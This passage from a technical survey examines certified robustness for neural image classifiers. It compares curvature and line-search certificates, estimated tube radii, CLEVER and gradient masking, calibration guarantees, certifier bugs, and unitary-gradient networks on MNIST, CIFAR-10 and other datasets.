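The squared factor makes the bound grow quickly with depth when layers have Lipschitz constants above 1. For six identical layers, each with K = c, the bound for the whole network is 6c if every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, but 2,016c if every layer has constant 2 and the constants simply multiply. Entesari and colleagues reduce this growth with a tighter method for bounding the Lipschitz constant of several layers together, and they also build some networks entirely from layers with constant 1.

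Their formula also allows M to depend on the input. The certificate at x needs only a limit on how much the gradient elsewhere can differ from the gradient at x, not between any two points. They call this limit an anchored constant. In their tests on MNIST, anchored constants were substantially smaller than global ones.

Singla and Feizi similarly bounded the curvature only in a region around each input. The average certificate for a two-layer network rose from 0.50 to 0.58 with ordinary training, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 with training for low curvature. With more layers, the straightforward version of this method brought no significant improvement.

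The decline of their certificates with depth, described in the previous section, looks worse next to a method that doesn't use curvature. CROWN, an established verifier that encloses a network between linear functions, gave these average certificates on the same sigmoid networks:

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 3 | ordinary | 0.246 | 0.069 |
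| 4 | ordinary | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 2 | curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

With ordinary training, the four-layer curvature certificate is about 43 times smaller than CROWN's. The bound on M is too loose, since CROWN certifies that the predictions are stable at much larger distances. With the penalty, the curvature certificate is larger than CROWN's.

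Certified accuracy depends on training in the same way. At a radius of 0.5, Singla and Feizi certified none of the predictions of the ordinary three- and four-layer networks. The penalty alone raised certified accuracy to 88 per cent for the three-layer network and 90 per cent for the four-layer network, and adding adversarial training raised it to 95 and 93 per cent respectively.

Entesari and colleagues compare methods on CIFAR-10. The Lipschitz-based method in the table also trains for large certificates. All figures are percentages of the test images.

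| Network and training | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 79.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional, Lipschitz-based | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| Fully connected, Lipschitz-based | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.60 |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.10 | 52.09 | 40.80 | 29.17 |

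The ordinary convolutional network is the most accurate but has no certificates at these radii. A curvature bound is therefore of little use for certifying a network that someone else has already trained. The bound works when it is part of training, which on CIFAR-10 lowered the convolutional design's accuracy by nearly 19 percentage points.

Adding the curvature penalty to a network that already had a Lipschitz constant of 1 lowered accuracy from 57.2 to 53.2 per cent but raised certified accuracy at 0.42 from 26.5 to 31.6 per cent.

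None of this covers ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous. However, the method of Entesari and colleagues does not need a second derivative everywhere, so it accepts the exponential linear unit, an activation function whose slope is continuous but has a kink at zero.

### What speaks for the line search

The line search takes little computation and does not require M. It also runs on ReLU networks, although the distance theorem does not cover them. Once M is known, Entesari and colleagues' certificate takes even less computation, with one evaluation and one gradient per rival. Singla and Feizi's version takes up to 600 gradient steps, because it tries up to 30 multipliers with up to 20 steps each.

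A better argument for the line search is that, inside the tube, t(x)/ρ* is always between 68 and 100 per cent of the true distance d(x), however small that distance is. The curvature certificate has no such guarantee if the bound on M is loose. At (0.5, 0), replacing the true value M = 2 with a valid but loose bound of 200 reduces the certificate from 0.851 to 0.096, while t stays at 1.5.

But the loose bound shrinks the tube even more. The proven tube radius is proportional to 1/M, so it falls from 0.065 to about 0.0007, and the capped certificate falls with it. Away from the boundary, the curvature certificate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√M. With a poor M, the line search still estimates the distance well near the boundary, but it gives hardly any input a useful certificate.

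The line search can therefore give a competitive certificate only if the tube radius does not come from a loose global bound. In their experiments, Brau and colleagues estimate the radius from test images. The minimum of t/ρ and this estimate is a certificate only if the estimate does not exceed the true radius.

### Rounding and programming errors

Rounding can make any of these certificates unsound, not only the one for linear classifiers. Jin and colleagues also attacked two neural network verifiers. They first found adversarial images, then tested whether each verifier would certify a radius equal to the length of the perturbation, as computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A sound verifier should certify none of these radii. β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a very small network. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method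 that handles the on–off states of ReLU units directly, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units.

Programming mistakes can do far more harm than rounding errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the published code of a well-known Lipschitz-based certifier by Leino and colleagues.

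One bug was in the certifier's calculation of Lipschitz constants for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. These changes cancelled out, so the network's robustness stayed essentially the same, but the certifier computed tiny Lipschitz constants. It reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

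Another mistake, in the final comparison of scores, made the code certify any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true distance is zero. With access to the network's weights, Tobler and colleagues could find such inputs by gradient descent. The remaining flaw was that the computed Lipschitz constant rounded to zero for extremely small weights, which also made the certified radius unlimited.

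The certifier also relies on the power method, which underestimates the norm if it stops early. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the true norm from above. Gram iteration starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix W, which is never less than the norm of W. It then replaces W by WᵀW, whose norm is the square of W's, repeats the calculation and takes the appropriate root.

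The matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 4. Successive steps of Gram iteration give 5, 4.28, 4.05 and 4.002, while those of the power method, started from (1, 1), give 3.54, 3.78, 3.92 and 3.97. If the bound were this matrix's norm alone, stopping the power method at its first value would make every certified radius 13 per cent too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language that checks a mathematical proof of the code, and used exact fractions instead of floating-point. The guarantee reduced the certified radius very little. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74 per cent of test predictions at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76 per cent for the unverified code. Attacks showed that no sound method could certify more than about 97.5 per cent.

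Certifying one output took about 8 milliseconds, but computing the Lipschitz bounds beforehand took 20 minutes for a network trained on pictures of clothing and hours for one trained on CIFAR-10. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that layers normally add), and it still has some separate, known floating-point issues.

Low precision during training can also cause problems. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues gives the example of LipNeXt, a recent design that uses reduced precision to maintain its Lipschitz constraint with less computation. The validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, so checking only the certification step is not enough.

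Curvature certificates have the same weaknesses. Singla and Feizi compute layer norms with 25 steps of the power method, and Entesari and colleagues also suggest using it. If the method underestimates a norm, M is also too small and the certificate is too large.

The formula itself is also delicate, because it subtracts two numbers that are nearly equal when the curvature is low. Take g = 1, M = 0.000001 and a score of 0.09. The correct certificate is 0.09. In 32-bit arithmetic, g² + 2M|f(x)| rounds up, and the formula returns 0.119, which is about a third too large and lies beyond the boundary. An equivalent formula avoids the subtraction:

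2|f(x)| / (√(g² + 2M|f(x)|) + g).

It gives 0.09 to within rounding error. To make the result strictly sound, a program must still round it down and use a proven upper bound on g, which interval arithmetic can supply. A capped certificate needs the same care with σ(ρ), and its line search must return a distance provably no greater than the distance to the first crossing.

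## Measured tube radii and tests against attacks

Brau and colleagues estimated the tube radius from test images because, according to Brau's thesis, the regularity ratio m/M cannot be calculated explicitly. Their experiments date from 2022 and use networks that are small by current standards. The thesis reports the same experiments, and no independent group appears to have repeated them.

### Networks and reference distances

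Brau and colleagues trained four networks without any defence against attacks, using the datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes).

Checking the line search requires the true distance d(x), which nobody can compute exactly for networks of this size. They therefore ran three attacks on each image and used the length of the shortest perturbation found as the reference distance D(x).

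The most expensive attack, the iterative penalty method, minimises

‖δ‖ + c·max(0, L(x + δ)),

where L is the predicted class's lead over its best rival and c sets the penalty for failing to change the prediction. For each c, the attack takes up to 10,000 gradient steps, and it repeats this for 12 values of c. The second attack, DDN, searches on a sphere around the image and adjusts the radius after each success or failure. The third is DeepFool. In the 2022 preprint, Brau and colleagues used the penalty method alone. They added the others for the journal version because, for a few images, these found shorter perturbations.

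| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Mean D | Mean t | Mean DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99% | 1.172 | 1.467 | 1.526 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 91% | 0.255 | 0.385 | 0.318 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 91.2% | 0.283 | 0.483 | 0.346 |
| GTSRB | MicronNet | 98.8% | 1.204 | 1.667 | 1.516 |

The line-search distances t come from the Closest Boundary strategy with bisection. It used about 17 network evaluations per rival class, while the penalty method used between 30,000 and 51,000.

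The means cover only correctly classified images on which the algorithms converged. They also exclude images with a reference distance of at least 2.0 for MNIST and GTSRB, and at least 0.5 for the other two datasets. The preprint's means are larger, for example 0.493 instead of 0.283 for the CIFAR-10 reference distance. The preprint mentions no distance limits, so much of the difference probably comes from images far from the boundary.

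On CIFAR-10, dividing the mean t by ρ* = 1.461 gives 0.331, which is above the mean reference distance of 0.283. On Fashion-MNIST, the two values are 0.264 and 0.255. Without a cap, t/ρ* is therefore too large on average to be a lower bound for these two datasets, even though the means exclude the most distant images. DeepFool's distances are closer to the reference on three of the four datasets. The line search does better near the boundary, where Brau and colleagues found its estimates accurate.

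The scale of these distances is unclear. Brau and colleagues introduce the problem with pixel values between 0 and 1, but later say they normalised the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with the same mean and standard deviation, and also standardised the traffic sign images. If, for example, they measured distances after dividing pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.3, a distance of 0.59 would be 0.18 on the original scale.

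### The estimated tube radius

The estimated tube radius σ̂(ρ) is the smallest reference distance at which the ratio t/D exceeds ρ:

σ̂(ρ) = min D(x) over all sampled images with t(x)/D(x) > ρ.

Brau and colleagues computed σ̂ on a random 60 per cent of each test set. For example, a sample of four images might have reference distances 0.05, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.30 and line-search distances 0.06, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.60. The ratios of line-search to reference distance are then 1.2, 1.3, 1.79 and 2.0. For ρ = 1.461, the last two images break the bound, so σ̂ is 0.14, the smaller of their reference distances. For ρ = 1.9, only the last image breaks it, so σ̂ is 0.30.

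The Closest Boundary strategy with bisection gave these values:

| ρ | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| ρ* ≈ 1.461 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

The estimate never falls as ρ rises, because fewer images break the bound when ρ is larger. At ρ = √2, where the published formula does not guarantee any tube, the estimated radii are well above zero.

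At ρ*, the estimated radius is about half the mean reference distance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and about a third on Fashion-MNIST. Few test images lie that close to the boundary: 970 for MNIST, 715 for Fashion-MNIST and 852 for CIFAR-10, each out of 10,000, and 745 for GTSRB. For the rest, σ̂ can limit the capped certificate.

Researchers often report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141. With a cap of 0.13, certified accuracy at that radius is zero. If the cap were measured on normalised inputs, converting it to the original pixel scale would make it even smaller.

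Brau and colleagues suggest using σ̂ as a measure of how regular a model is. But σ̂ is a length, so it also depends on the pixel scale and on how far the boundary lies from typical images. The LeNet for MNIST has a radius seven times that of the LeNet for clothing, but only 1.6 times as large relative to the mean reference distance.

Other versions of the search gave smaller radii. With Newton's method instead of bisection, the Closest Boundary radius on CIFAR-10 rounds to 0.00. Fast Outer Boundary, which searches only towards the runner-up class, gave 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on GTSRB at ρ*. In the preprint, Brau and colleagues reported 0.13 and 0.37 for the same two cases, although all the Closest Boundary values in the table above are the same in both versions. A shorter reference distance for even one image, or a different random sample, could have caused the drop from the preprint to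 the journal version.

### Attacks no longer than the bound

In a separate test, Brau and colleagues attacked each image with perturbations shorter than t(x)/ρ*. If the bound holds, no such attack can succeed on an image inside the tube. They used DDN, DeepFool, the fast gradient method (a single step along the gradient) and projected gradient descent, which takes many steps while staying within the allowed distance.

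On MNIST and GTSRB, no attack succeeded on an image with a reference distance below σ̂. A few did on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the reported counts are inconsistent. In the journal version, the main text gives one image per dataset, while a figure caption gives three for Fashion-MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. In the preprint, the text also gives one per dataset, but the caption gives one overall. The thesis softens the claim that attack success drops to zero inside the estimated tube, giving "about zero" instead.

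This test is not fully independent of the estimation of σ̂. For an image in the 60 per cent sample with a reference distance below σ̂, t/ρ* is at most D by the definition of σ̂, and D is at most the length of the perturbations that DDN and DeepFool have already found. On such an image, these two attacks can break the bound only if a second run finds a shorter perturbation than the first. The test therefore adds information mainly through the two new attacks and the 40 per cent of images outside the sample. It also leaves out the penalty method, which found the shortest perturbations on average of the three reference attacks.

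### Comparison with CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* proposes CLEVER, a method that estimates the local Lipschitz certificate min(|f(x)|/L_R, R) by sampling. Here L_R is the largest gradient norm within distance R of x. CLEVER measures the gradient norm at many random points in this ball and estimates L_R using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution and takes the distribution's finite upper end as the estimate (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026).

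Brau and colleagues used the CLEVER implementation described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which also caps the score at R. CLEVER therefore uses a chosen cap and estimates the slope, while the line-search certificate uses a chosen factor ρ and estimates the cap.

The comparison covers only images inside the estimated tube. A failure means that the supposed lower bound exceeds the reference distance.

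| Dataset | Mean t/ρ* | Mean CLEVER score | Failures of t/ρ* | Failures of CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21% | 32.27% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12% | 48.94% |
| GTSRB | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.54% | 66.58% |

The conditions strongly favour the line search. To equalise computation, Brau and colleagues limited CLEVER to 20 evaluations instead of the recommended 500 × 1,024 = 512,000. With so few samples, CLEVER easily misses the parts of the ball where the function is steepest, which makes L_R too small and the score too large. The choice of images also helps the line search, because σ̂ marks off the region where t/ρ* worked on most of these same images. The results show that CLEVER is unreliable with 20 evaluations, but not how it performs at its recommended settings.

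The failure rates of t/ρ* correspond to 2, 1, 1 and 4 images. The image that determines σ̂ breaks the bound by definition, so it may account for one failure in each dataset. Even so, there are failures on MNIST and GTSRB, where there were none in the attack test, possibly because the reference distances include the penalty method and the attack test does not.

### Gradient masking

Even with many samples, CLEVER does not give a proven bound. As Goodfellow (2018) writes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust.

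The counterexample takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and rounds its inputs to 255 levels per unit. This barely changes the predictions, but it makes the network's output constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER then samples only zero gradients, and its robustness estimate for the network is extremely high.

CLEVER requires a Lipschitz continuous network, which this one is not, but Goodfellow repairs the example by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a random sample is to land on one. If the network takes a single number as input and the ramps cover one hundred-millionth of each step, the recommended 512,000 samples all miss the ramps about 99.5 per cent of the time.

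Ordinary networks can behave similarly by accident. A sigmoid unit with a very large input has a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Goodfellow also objects that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, before any final sigmoid, and samples widely enough to reach beyond small regions with masked gradients. For rounding layers, it proposes keeping the layer when computing the output but replacing it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. This substitution works if the user knows which layer causes the problem, but it does not answer the objection about silent failures.

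The line search is less exposed to masking because it takes a single gradient at x and then evaluates the actual scores along the line. If rounding makes that gradient zero, the search has no direction, and the failure is obvious. A non-zero gradient that points the wrong way is more dangerous because it can make t(x) much too large. Comparing t with the reference distance D can miss this error, because all three reference attacks also follow gradients. Masking can therefore inflate D as well and keep t/D below ρ.

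### Why the estimated tube tends to be too wide

Even with exact distances, σ̂(ρ) would be at least as large as the true tube radius σ(ρ), because σ̂ depends on the closest violation in a sample and σ on the closest among all possible inputs. A sound cap would have to be a lower bound on σ. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that σ̂ is an empirical upper bound and that they have no result on its accuracy.

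The reference distances add a second error in the same direction. As *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out, every minimum-norm attack returns an upper bound on the true distance. Taking the smallest distance from several attacks reduces the error but does not remove it. Overestimating D lowers t/D, so some violations are missed, and the rest appear further from the boundary than they are. Both effects increase σ̂.

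Even small errors in the measured distance can hide a violation of the bound. Suppose an image has a true distance of 0.100 and a line-search distance of 0.150. The ratio is 1.5, so the image violates the bound at ρ* = 1.461. If the best attack finds a perturbation of length 0.104, the measured ratio is 1.442 and the violation goes undetected. The estimated tube may then extend well past this image.

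### A guarantee on average

σ̂ is not a proven tube radius, but it supports a weaker statistical guarantee, which Brau and colleagues do not give. Suppose we compute σ̂ from n calibration inputs and then receive a new one. Assume that the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from the same source. If we measure the new input's distance with the same attacks, the chance that it breaks the bound inside the estimated tube is at most 1/(n + 1).

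To prove this, let v(x) = D(x) if t(x) > ρ·D(x), and let v(x) be infinite otherwise. Then σ̂ is the smallest v among the calibration inputs.

1. The new input breaks the bound inside the estimated tube exactly when its v is smaller than all n calibration values.
2. At most one of the n + 1 inputs can have a v smaller than all the others.
3. By exchangeability, each input is equally likely to be that one, so the chance for the new input is at most 1/(n + 1).

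The same limit applies to the capped certificate min(t(x)/ρ, σ̂), because it exceeds D(x) exactly when t(x)/ρ and σ̂ both exceed D(x), which is the event in the first step.

With 6,000 calibration images, 60 per cent of a test set of 10,000, the limit is 1/6,001, or about 0.017 per cent. At least k of the other 4,000 images break the bound inside the estimated tube only if the k closest violations all fall outside the calibration sample. The probability of this is about 0.4^k, or 40 per cent for one violation, 6 per cent for three and 1 per cent for five. One violation on CIFAR-10 would therefore be unremarkable, but five would suggest that the later attacks found shorter perturbations than the reference attacks.

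The limit of 1/(n + 1) applies to the failure rate averaged over both the new input and the random choice of calibration set, so a particular calibration set can give a higher rate. If the inputs are independent, the probability that the failure rate exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For n = 6,000, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 0.05 per cent.

Calibration also gives no guarantee for any individual input. Suppose one image in 20,000 shows an unusual traffic sign, and the bound fails for every such image close to the boundary. A calibration set of 6,000 images contains none of them about 74 per cent of the time. The estimated tube may then be so wide that all of these signs get false certificates, while the average failure rate stays below 0.017 per cent.

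Exchangeability also fails if an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who knows where the line search is inaccurate can submit those inputs, and the average over ordinary images does not apply to them. A sound certificate holds for every input, including those an attacker chooses.

The guarantee also applies to the measured distance D rather than the true distance d. We can fix this by replacing D with a proven lower bound on d for each calibration input, for example from a slow but sound verifier. By the same argument, the capped certificate then exceeds this lower bound with probability at most 1/(n + 1), so it exceeds d with at most that probability. If the verifier's bounds are loose, however, many inputs will appear to break the inequality and σ̂ will be very small.

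### Proxy certificates

Proxy certificates also rely on checking a fast test against a sound but slow certificate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from randomised smoothing, which typically needs about 2,000 network evaluations per image. Its proxy certificate replaces most of these with one evaluation on a noisy copy of the image, and approves the prediction if the score exceeds a threshold λ.

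They choose λ with conformal risk control, a statistical method for limiting average error. The error here is a false approval, in which the proxy approves an input even though a perturbation has changed its prediction. On n calibration images, they run the full certificate once per image and count the images that the proxy approves but the certificate does not. They then take the least strict λ for which

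(1 + that count)/(n + 1) ≤ α′.

The 1 is added because the new input may itself be a false approval. The argument for σ̂ is the special case where the count is zero, which gives 1/(n + 1).

We can relax σ̂ in the same way. If we accept false certificates for 1 per cent of inputs, we can set the cap at the 60th smallest violating distance among 6,000 calibration images instead of the smallest. The chance of a false certificate, relative to the measured distances, is then at most 60/6,001, just under 1 per cent. This raises the cap without running any new attacks.

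The proxy guarantee also covers perturbed inputs, which the simple argument for σ̂ does not. Only the original, unperturbed input must be exchangeable with the calibration images, and an attacker may then move it by up to r. To allow for this, Zargarbashi and colleagues lower the permitted error rate α to

α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/s),

where s is the noise level and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 5 per cent and s = 0.5, this gives 2.7 per cent at r = 0.14 and 0.4 per cent at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75, it is about 0.08 per cent, which requires about 1,200 calibration images even if the proxy makes no errors on them. They used between 200 and 500, which probably explains why they report no result for the basic method at that radius.

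On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they obtained these results with a ResNet-50:

| Radius | Approved by smoothing | Approved by proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% |

The proxy loses more approvals at larger radii, where the permitted error rate is lower. Deciding whether to approve an image takes one evaluation and choosing the predicted class takes another 50, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. The full certificate can also be run whenever the proxy rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this approved 72.4 per cent of images with an average of 829 evaluations. That share is higher than for smoothing alone because it includes the proxy's false approvals.

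Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the error rate can exceed α for a particular class or calibration set. In one test with a larger network and no perturbation, the measured rate was 5.79 per cent, above the permitted 5 per cent. They recommend the method for tasks where occasional errors are acceptable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run a compute-intensive certificate.

The line-search distance t could in principle serve as the quick-to-compute score in such a scheme, because raising the threshold that t must exceed can only shrink the set of approved inputs. The calibration would then not need a tube, a smooth boundary or a reference distance from attacks. But it would still need a sound certificate for the calibration images, and the guarantee would still hold only on average.

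## Classifiers whose score equals the distance near the boundary

The tubes that Brau and colleagues estimated are thin, and none of their radii is proven. One can instead design a classifier whose score equals the distance to the boundary, which makes a search unnecessary.

For a binary score f, the signed distance function is

s(x) = d(x) where f(x) > 0, and s(x) = −d(x) elsewhere.

It gives the same predictions as f, and its absolute value is the largest possible certificate. Like the gradient of d, its gradient has length 1 wherever it exists, a property known as the eikonal equation:

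‖∇s(x)‖ = 1.

The value and the gradient together also give the nearest boundary point, x − s(x)·∇s(x). For a circle of radius 1 with positive scores outside, s(x) = ‖x‖ − 1. At (0.3, 0.4) the value is −0.5 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so the nearest boundary point is (0.3, 0.4) + 0.5·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8).

### From a unit gradient to an exact distance

The converse also holds near the boundary. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues proved this in 2023 in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, where they introduced the term signed distance classifier. If f is smooth in an open set U that contains the whole boundary of f, and its gradient has length 1 everywhere in U, then f equals the signed distance function in some open set around the boundary.

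Their proof uses a known result about paths that follow a gradient of constant length. A slightly different version, which follows the gradient from a boundary point p, also shows how far the equality extends.

1. The gradient has length 1, so the score rises by one unit per unit travelled.
2. The path is straight. The gradient changes along its own direction at the rate H∇f, where H is the Hessian, and differentiating ‖∇f‖² = 1 gives H∇f = 0.
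3. Now let p be the boundary point nearest to some input x. The segment from p to x is parallel to ∇f(p), so it lies on this straight path or on its backward continuation. The score at x is therefore d(x) or −d(x), as long as the segment stays inside U.

If U contains the tube of radius δ, the segment from x to p stays in U for every input x in the tube, because no point on the segment is further from p than x is. The score is therefore exact throughout the tube.

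The geometry of the boundary still limits the width of the tube. The signed distance is continuously differentiable only out to the reach of the boundary, so a smooth score cannot have a unit gradient in any wider tube.

### Why a smooth score cannot be exact everywhere

Brau and colleagues add that the only smooth functions whose gradient has norm 1 on the entire input space are affine, citing Sakai's *On Riemannian Manifolds Admitting a Function Whose Gradient Is of Constant Norm* (1996). The statement is correct, but Sakai presents it as already known for Euclidean space and then studies curved spaces.

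There is a short proof. Let v be the gradient at some point x. By the argument above, f(x + tv) = f(x) + t for every t, positive or negative. Since the slope never exceeds 1, any other point y satisfies

f(y) ≥ f(x) + t − ‖y − x − tv‖.

As t grows, the right-hand side approaches f(x) + v·(y − x). Letting t go to minus infinity gives the same expression as an upper bound. Therefore f(y) = f(x) + v·(y − x) for every y, so f is affine and its boundary is flat.

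The signed distance to a circle has a kink at the centre, where every boundary point is equally near, so the circle is not a counterexample. Any network that gives exact distances to a curved boundary must have such kinks somewhere.

### Sound everywhere, exact near the boundary

For a binary score F that is 1-Lipschitz (its Lipschitz constant is at most 1), the Lipschitz-margin certificate is |F(x)|. This certificate is sound at every input, whereas the line-search bound is sound only inside the tube. We therefore do not need to know where |F(x)| equals the distance to the decision boundary. Where it does not, the certificate is smaller than that distance but still valid.

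A one-dimensional zigzag function shows the difference. Let F(x) = x for x ≤ 1, then let F fall with slope −1 to 0.5 at x = 1.5 and rise with slope 1 after that. The only boundary point is x = 0.

| x | Score F(x) | True distance d(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

The score equals the true distance up to x = 1. At x = 1.5 it is 0.5, a third of the true distance, and beyond 1.5 it stays one unit too low. The slope has size 1 everywhere except at the two kinks, so a unit gradient almost everywhere does not guarantee an exact score. A line search from x = 1.2 would move right, where the score falls at first, and never reach the boundary. The certificate of 0.8 at x = 1.2 is still sound because the true distance is 1.2.

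For a 1-Lipschitz score F, one gradient and one extra evaluation can be enough to prove that |F(x)| equals d(x), the distance from x to the boundary. The point y = x − F(x)·∇F(x) is at most |F(x)| away from x. If F(y) = 0, then y is on the boundary, so d(x) ≤ |F(x)|. The Lipschitz bound gives d(x) ≥ |F(x)|, so the two are equal. The test fails at x = 1.2 in the zigzag, where y = 2 and F(y) = 1.

If a kink in the score touches the boundary, the score can also differ from the distance arbitrarily close to the boundary. For example, F(x, y) = max(x, y) is 1-Lipschitz and has a unit gradient everywhere except on the diagonal. At (t, t) with t > 0, the score is t, but the nearest boundary point is the corner at the origin, which is √2·t away. The certificate is therefore 71 per cent of the distance, however small t is.

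Requiring a score to be 1-Lipschitz doesn't restrict which boundaries a classifier can have. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a network's scores by the network's Lipschitz constant makes them 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 per cent accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, after assigning the labels at random. The constraint limits how steep the score can be, and therefore how large a margin the classifier can have near its boundary. They show that the signed distance function gives the largest certificates among binary classifiers with the highest possible accuracy.

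### Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks

Brau and colleagues built the Unitary-Gradient Neural Network (UGNN) to approximate a signed distance classifier. With several classes, they require the difference F_i − F_j between any two scores to have a gradient of length 1. Every such difference is then 1-Lipschitz, so the margin between the top two scores is a certificate without the usual division by √2.

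By the chain rule, the gradient of F_i − F_j is a product,

(W_i − W_j) · J_L ⋯ J_1,

where J_1, …, J_L are the derivative matrices of the layers and W_i is the row of the output layer for class i. The product has length 1 if W_i − W_j has length 1 and every J satisfies JJᵀ = I, which means that its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. A gradient then keeps its length as it passes back through each layer.

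Many standard components fail this condition. An inactive ReLU unit has slope zero, and the slopes of sigmoid and tanh units are mostly below 1. Brau and colleagues instead use the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1, or functions that sort pairs of numbers, such as MaxMin. They leave out batch normalisation and residual connections, and do not know whether the condition can hold for residual connections. They compute the weights of the convolutions and dense layers with formulas that produce orthogonal matrices.

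The condition also prevents a layer from having more outputs than inputs, whereas image networks normally start with three colour channels and add many more. The UGNN adds channels by rearranging pixels, which keeps the total number of values the same. Each of its five blocks applies two convolutions and then splits every channel into four, sending each pixel of a 2 × 2 square to a different channel. After five blocks, a 32 × 32 colour image has become 3,072 channels of one pixel each. Two dense layers and the output layer follow.

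The output layer's rows must all be exactly one unit apart. Perpendicular rows of length 1/√2 meet this requirement, since the squared distance between any two of them is ½ + ½ = 1. Brau and colleagues worried that using such rows would make training hard with many classes, so they also tried an "unbounded" version, in which an optimiser adjusts the rows until every pair is at distance 1.

The two versions can represent the same classifiers if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are classes. Rows at equal distances from one another form the corners of a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a tetrahedron, and adding a suitable vector, the same one for every row, makes them perpendicular. This changes all scores equally, so it does not change the predictions. Any difference between the versions must therefore come from training, and the measured differences were small.

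The requirement on pairs is strict when there are three or more classes. The gradients of F₁ − F₂, F₂ − F₃ and F₃ − F₁ sum to zero and all have length 1, so they form an equilateral triangle. In two dimensions, if the scores are smooth at a point where three classes meet, each class must occupy an angle of 120 degrees there. With one-dimensional inputs, no three-class score can meet the requirement.

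Brau and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with a loss that penalises margins below 0.5. They compared it with three 1-Lipschitz networks, each trained four times. Each ratio below is the certificate divided by the distance an attack found, averaged over correctly classified images. The attack had to keep every pixel in its valid range for raw pixels but not for normalised inputs.

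| Network | Accuracy, raw pixels | Accuracy, normalised | Ratio, raw pixels | Ratio, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LargeConvNet | 72.2% | 79.0% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| LipConvNet5 | 68.8% | 78.0% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| ResNet9 | 66.4% | 78.7% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| UGNN with MaxMin | 70.4% | 72.6% | 0.71 | 0.96 |

On normalised inputs, the UGNN's certificates average 96 per cent of the attack distance, although it classifies about 6 percentage points fewer images correctly than the others. The ratios cover correctly classified images at any distance from the boundary, not only those in a thin tube around it. Since attacks overestimate d(x), the true ratio may be higher. The score does not exactly equal the distance, which is unsurprising in a network with kinks. The theorem's smoothness condition probably fails wherever a kink crosses the boundary, so the guarantee depends only on the Lipschitz property.

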